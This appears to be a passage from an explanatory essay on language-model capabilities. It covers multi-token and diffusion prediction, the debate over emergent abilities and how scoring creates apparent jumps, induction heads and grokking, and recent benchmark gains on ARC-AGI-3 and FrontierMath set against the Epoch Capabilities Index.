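These results complicate LeCun's argument. In his formula, each extra token only adds another chance of error, but extra tokens also provide computation that some problems require. The results also complicate the elicitation view. A base model can write out steps if the prompt shows it how, so in that sense it already had the ability. But training a model to reason at length changes how much computation goes into each answer, and for some problems that determines whether the network can solve them.

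### Predicting several tokens, or in any order

A chain of thought still grows by one token at a time, from left to right. Some developers have changed this as well. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts the next $k$ tokens from each position, and the loss becomes

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(x_{i+j}\mid x_{\le i})$$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary loss apart from the averaging. DeepSeek used a version of multi-token prediction when it pretrained DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it made R1. After training, a developer can discard the extra predictions and have the model write one token at a time as usual, so only the training goal has changed. Ordinary prediction already rewards looking ahead, as the choice of "an" before "astronomer" showed, but the new goal rewards it more directly.

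Diffusion language models differ more. In the most common kind, training hides tokens at random places in a text, and the model predicts them from the visible text on either side. To write an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in a few at a time, in any order. LLaDA, a diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, was never trained on next-token prediction in the usual sense, but its developers report that it roughly matches Llama 3 8B on many standard tests.

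The mathematics makes this less surprising. The probability of a two-word text is the same in either order:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

A perfect predictor would therefore produce the same texts whichever order it used. For real models, the order affects how hard the task is, as Cao and Vempala's example of prime factors showed.

Filling in several tokens at once can produce words that don't fit together. Suppose a two-word gap should contain "San Francisco" half of the time and "New York" the other half. A model that picks both words at once and independently writes "San York" a quarter of the time. It can avoid this by filling the gap in two passes, but this is slower. Diffusion may also require more computation for training. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines an estimate that diffusion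 models need 16 times as much pretraining computation to match ordinary ones.

The limit on sequential work doesn't depend on the order in which a model writes its answer either. A diffusion model that fills in its whole answer in a fixed number of passes gets a fixed number of rounds of computation, so it should have the same trouble with the cups as a transformer that answers at once.

Next-token prediction therefore seems to matter less than either side of the dispute often assumes. LLaDA is a diffusion model and does not work by predicting the next token, yet it looks much like an ordinary model of its size. This counts against the claim that next-token prediction prevents a chatbot from reasoning, and also against the claim that dropping it is enough to make a different kind of system, even before any refinement.

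## Whether larger scale brings jumps in kind

Some researchers hold that a large enough model can do things a smaller one can't do at all, even when developers trained both the same way. On this view, the change in kind comes from scaling, and refinement makes use of the new abilities.

The idea is that a large enough increase in quantity produces a change in kind. Heating water by one degree usually just makes it warmer, but at 100 degrees it boils. Physicists call such a change a phase transition. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, says that the release of ChatGPT was like a phase transition for the field, because language models suddenly seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away. But ChatGPT is a poor example of what scale does by itself, because OpenAI made it by refining an existing model with human feedback.

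### Abilities that appear at a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the claim its standard form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores on a task that needs the ability stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared, in parameters and in arithmetic operations during training.

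| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, the exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
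| Gaining from a chain of thought on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Gaining from written working on eight-digit sums, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |

Results on the test of word meanings are a reason for caution about claims that the training goal rules out an ability. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the network's design or its left-to-right prediction goal might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test without the design change they had proposed. Its score rose sharply between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, but Google trained no version in between, so the results don't show how sudden the rise was.

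In some of these cases, whether a refinement worked depended on the model's size. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only in a much larger model. That threshold soon fell, as another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, and InstructGPT's developers refined a 1.3-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones in human ratings. The smaller PaLM also beat chance on 14 tasks on which two models with more than twice as many parameters had not, possibly because of better training text. Wei and colleagues accept that an ability has no fixed threshold, and the last row of the table shows how much it can vary. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add five-digit numbers in one go, while a model with 40 million benefited from writing out the steps of longer sums.

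### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token has the same independent chance of being right, and the test accepts only a perfect answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
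|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

This is LeCun's $p^n$ again, with $n = 10$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds four correct tokens and 35 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token but 55 points. Someone who looked only at the scores would think most of the progress came at the end.

A small test can miss a rare ability. A model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. The researcher then records the ability as absent, which is the same mistake that pass@k guards against.

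Multiple-choice scores can also jump when the underlying probabilities change only a little. If the right option's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while its strongest rival's falls from 0.35 to 0.28, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

When Schaeffer and his co-authors redrew the graphs with continuous measures such as the loss, they found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They allowed that some jumps might be real. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six of their tasks, the loss on the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance, but they couldn't predict from this the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

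The strength of the objection depends on what we mean by "what a model does". For someone who needs the whole answer, as with the earlier 20-step task, the rise from 0.1 to 90 per cent is a real change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously. It reasonably can if we mean which tasks the model can perform, but an all-or-nothing score is almost no evidence that the network has started to compute in a new way.

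The objection does weaken the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. A researcher who knows that answers are ten tokens long, and expects accuracy per token to reach 0.9, can predict a score of about 35 per cent. Researchers rarely know such a simple formula for real tasks, but that gap in their knowledge is not evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but that others still appear on continuous measures, in the loss on single examples, and in the network's internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes apparent jumps caused by the measure from the real formation of a mechanism. It says that anyone claiming emergence should first specify the series of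 models and the measure.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions* followed a small model through training using only continuous measures, including its vocabulary and the length of the words it wrote. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time, and an all-or-nothing score can't have caused that. But the model stayed the same size, so the result shows a sudden change with more training, but not what would happen with more parameters.

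### How a mechanism can form suddenly

The best-understood sudden change inside language models is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that let a network continue a pattern it has met earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions a character called Orla Venn and later reaches the word "Orla" again. The name is invented, so the network can't have learned it in pretraining. It can still predict "Venn" in two steps:

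1. An attention head in an early layer passes information from each token to the next one. The position of "Venn" now carries a label that amounts to "the token before this was Orla".
2. When "Orla" comes up again, a head in a later layer searches the earlier text for a position with that label. It finds "Venn" and raises the probability of "Venn" as the next token.

Each step is useless without the other. The later head has nothing to find until the labels exist, and labels that no head reads don't lower the loss. This can make the change sudden even though training is gradual. As a toy model, let $a$ be the strength of the labelling and $b$ the strength of the search, and suppose that the benefit is their product, $ab$. Training strengthens each part in proportion to how much it would help, and that depends on the other part:

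$$\frac{da}{dt} = b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a$$

If both start at 0.01, the benefit is $0.0001\,e^{2t}$. It reaches 1 at about $t = 4.6$, and nine tenths of the gain comes in the last quarter of that time. The benefit grows continuously, but it would appear flat for a long stretch and then climb steeply.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that real models behave much like this. They measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start, which shows how well it uses what came before. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and the loss curve had a bump at the same point. One-layer models, which can't chain the two steps, showed no such change. The measure is continuous, so the scoring objection doesn't apply.

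Going from one layer to two is therefore a change of scale that makes a new mechanism possible, though it is about the smallest such change there is. Modern language models all have far more than two layers and acquire induction heads early in pretraining, so these heads don't distinguish a large model from a small one, and they don't come from refinement.

Grokking, a delayed form of generalisation, is the other standard example. Researchers at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock. In one case, the network got almost every training sum right within about a thousand steps, apparently by memorising the answers, but was still close to chance on sums it hadn't seen. It solved the new sums as well only after training for roughly a thousand times as long.

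Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined the inner workings of a network of this kind and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation. This method developed while the score on new sums was still flat, and the score rose sharply as the network lost its memorised answers. The network did switch from one way of computing to another, which is as close to a change in kind as anything in this field, but it switched gradually, and the score reflected only the end of the process. It is unknown whether large models acquire abilities like coding in this way, since a network with one small task has far fewer methods available.

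### What size stands in for

Model size may not be the right measure to plot scores against. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, has a quarter as many parameters as its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of computation in training, and both beat chance on MMLU. Wei and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text. The graphs looked much the same, because the models trained with more computation also had lower perplexity.

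In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested the idea more directly by pretraining models of several sizes on the same data and comparing them at equal loss. A small model trained for longer did about as well on test tasks as a large one with the same loss. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, including when the scores were continuous. Task performance thus seems to depend more on how well a base model predicts text than on how many parameters it has.

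That supports the predictor view, since it ties new abilities to better prediction. But loss is useful only for comparing base models trained on similar text, because refinement can make a model a better assistant while making it worse at prediction, as it did with Llama 2.

Charlie Snell and colleagues, also in 2024, looked for early signs of an ability in models too small to show it. They found that fine-tuning small models on the task moved the take-off point towards less capable models, and that more fine-tuning data moved it further. They used this pattern to estimate where the take-off would come without fine-tuning. In some cases, their estimates correctly predicted the results of models trained with up to four times as much computation.

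This suggests that some jumps in prompted scores occur because larger models more easily show an ability that smaller models nearly have, as a supporter of elicitation would expect. The method can't prove this, though, because fine-tuning on thousands of examples may teach the ability and not just reveal it.

Chance can also make two networks of the same size, trained on the same text, turn out differently, because they start from different random parameters. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models on artificial tasks and found that on some tasks the copies fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that didn't. The share of copies that learned the task rose smoothly with model size.

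Suppose 10 per cent of small copies of a model succeed at a task and 80 per cent of large copies do. A company that trains one of each has a 72 per cent chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed. It will probably report a new ability, although the odds of success rose gradually with size. Nobody can easily check how often this happens with commercial models, because a large pretraining run costs too much to repeat many times.

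### Two tests that models suddenly passed

Most of the arguments above are about models from before 2024, and more recent systems give clearer examples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People solve essentially all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, the highest being Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

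That score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a run with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a lower reasoning setting, for \$19,000 instead of \$26,000. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that both runs used the same model.

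The harness had already mattered for an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, without changing GPT-5.6 Sol itself. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six with the new settings. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but the example shows that a low score can result from what the software discards. Anyone who read the leaderboard as a measure of what models could do would have wrongly concluded that the later levels were beyond them.

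Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent at launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10 per cent in early 2026, and that GPT-5.5 later reached about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 88 per cent. In September, fourteen months after the launch, Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to OpenAI results cited by Vellum, a software company.

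The first and last of these scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set with 43 problems in this tier instead of 50, and the scores from GPT-5.5 onwards use that set. Earlier models could not get credit for right answers where the answer key was wrong, so the correction may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

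### Steady progress overall, sudden progress on one test

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, rose steadily over the same period. It combines many tests into one number per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024.

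The two patterns are compatible. As Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains, the method gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty. The score on a single test then follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. Take a test with $D = 160$ and $s = 0.4$. A model at 152 scores 4 per cent, one at 160 scores 50 and one at 168 scores 96. At 14 points a year, the best models cover those 16 points in about fourteen months, much as they did on FrontierMath. Before that stretch the test seems hopeless, and after it the test is useless for comparing models.

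The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in under six months, which would need a curve more than twice as steep. The curve could be that steep because the benchmark's problems are alike, so that a model which can solve one can solve most of the others. But since $s$ can take whatever value fits the scores, the formula shows only that steady progress could have produced the jump.

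The steady line may also consist of many small jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes theories in which a network learns separate skills, each of them suddenly. If there are a thousand such skills and models acquire them at different sizes, each jump moves the average by a tenth of a per cent and the total looks smooth. A straight line on the index is therefore evidence against one large jump in all skills at once, but we can infer little from it about whether any particular skill arrived suddenly.

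The line is also less certain near the top, where few tests are still hard enough to measure the best models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of an analysis that includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period. Because the estimate depends so much on that choice, it can't establish whether there was a break.

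The newest releases are still uneven. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 for Fable 5.1. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9. OpenAI's next flagship improved more evenly. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 on one of scientific work, each for less than a third of the cost.

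### Dividing the credit

None of these gains can be attributed to scale alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and the harness also contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 result. Epoch AI has tried to separate the effect of training computation from that of better software by comparing models that reach the same capability with different amounts of computation. This is sensible, but companies tend to increase computation and improve methods at the same time, so the separation is bound to be rough. It also wouldn't show which improvement in method caused the gain.

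The timing suggests that refinement accounts for a large part of the recent gains. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's progress on difficult tests had come largely without larger training runs. In April 2024, the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, which Epoch AI notes roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Models without that kind of training improved by only 6 points a year. The comparison is slightly biased against these models, because developers shifted their effort to reasoning models and Epoch's series of record-setting non-reasoning models ends in February 2025.

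Two models in Epoch's data come closer to an experiment because they grew out of the same pretrained network and have the same number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek R1, which came out less than a month later, scores 139.7. The difference of 6.6 points equals almost half a year of progress at the frontier. It comes from R1's further training and its much longer chains of thought, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.
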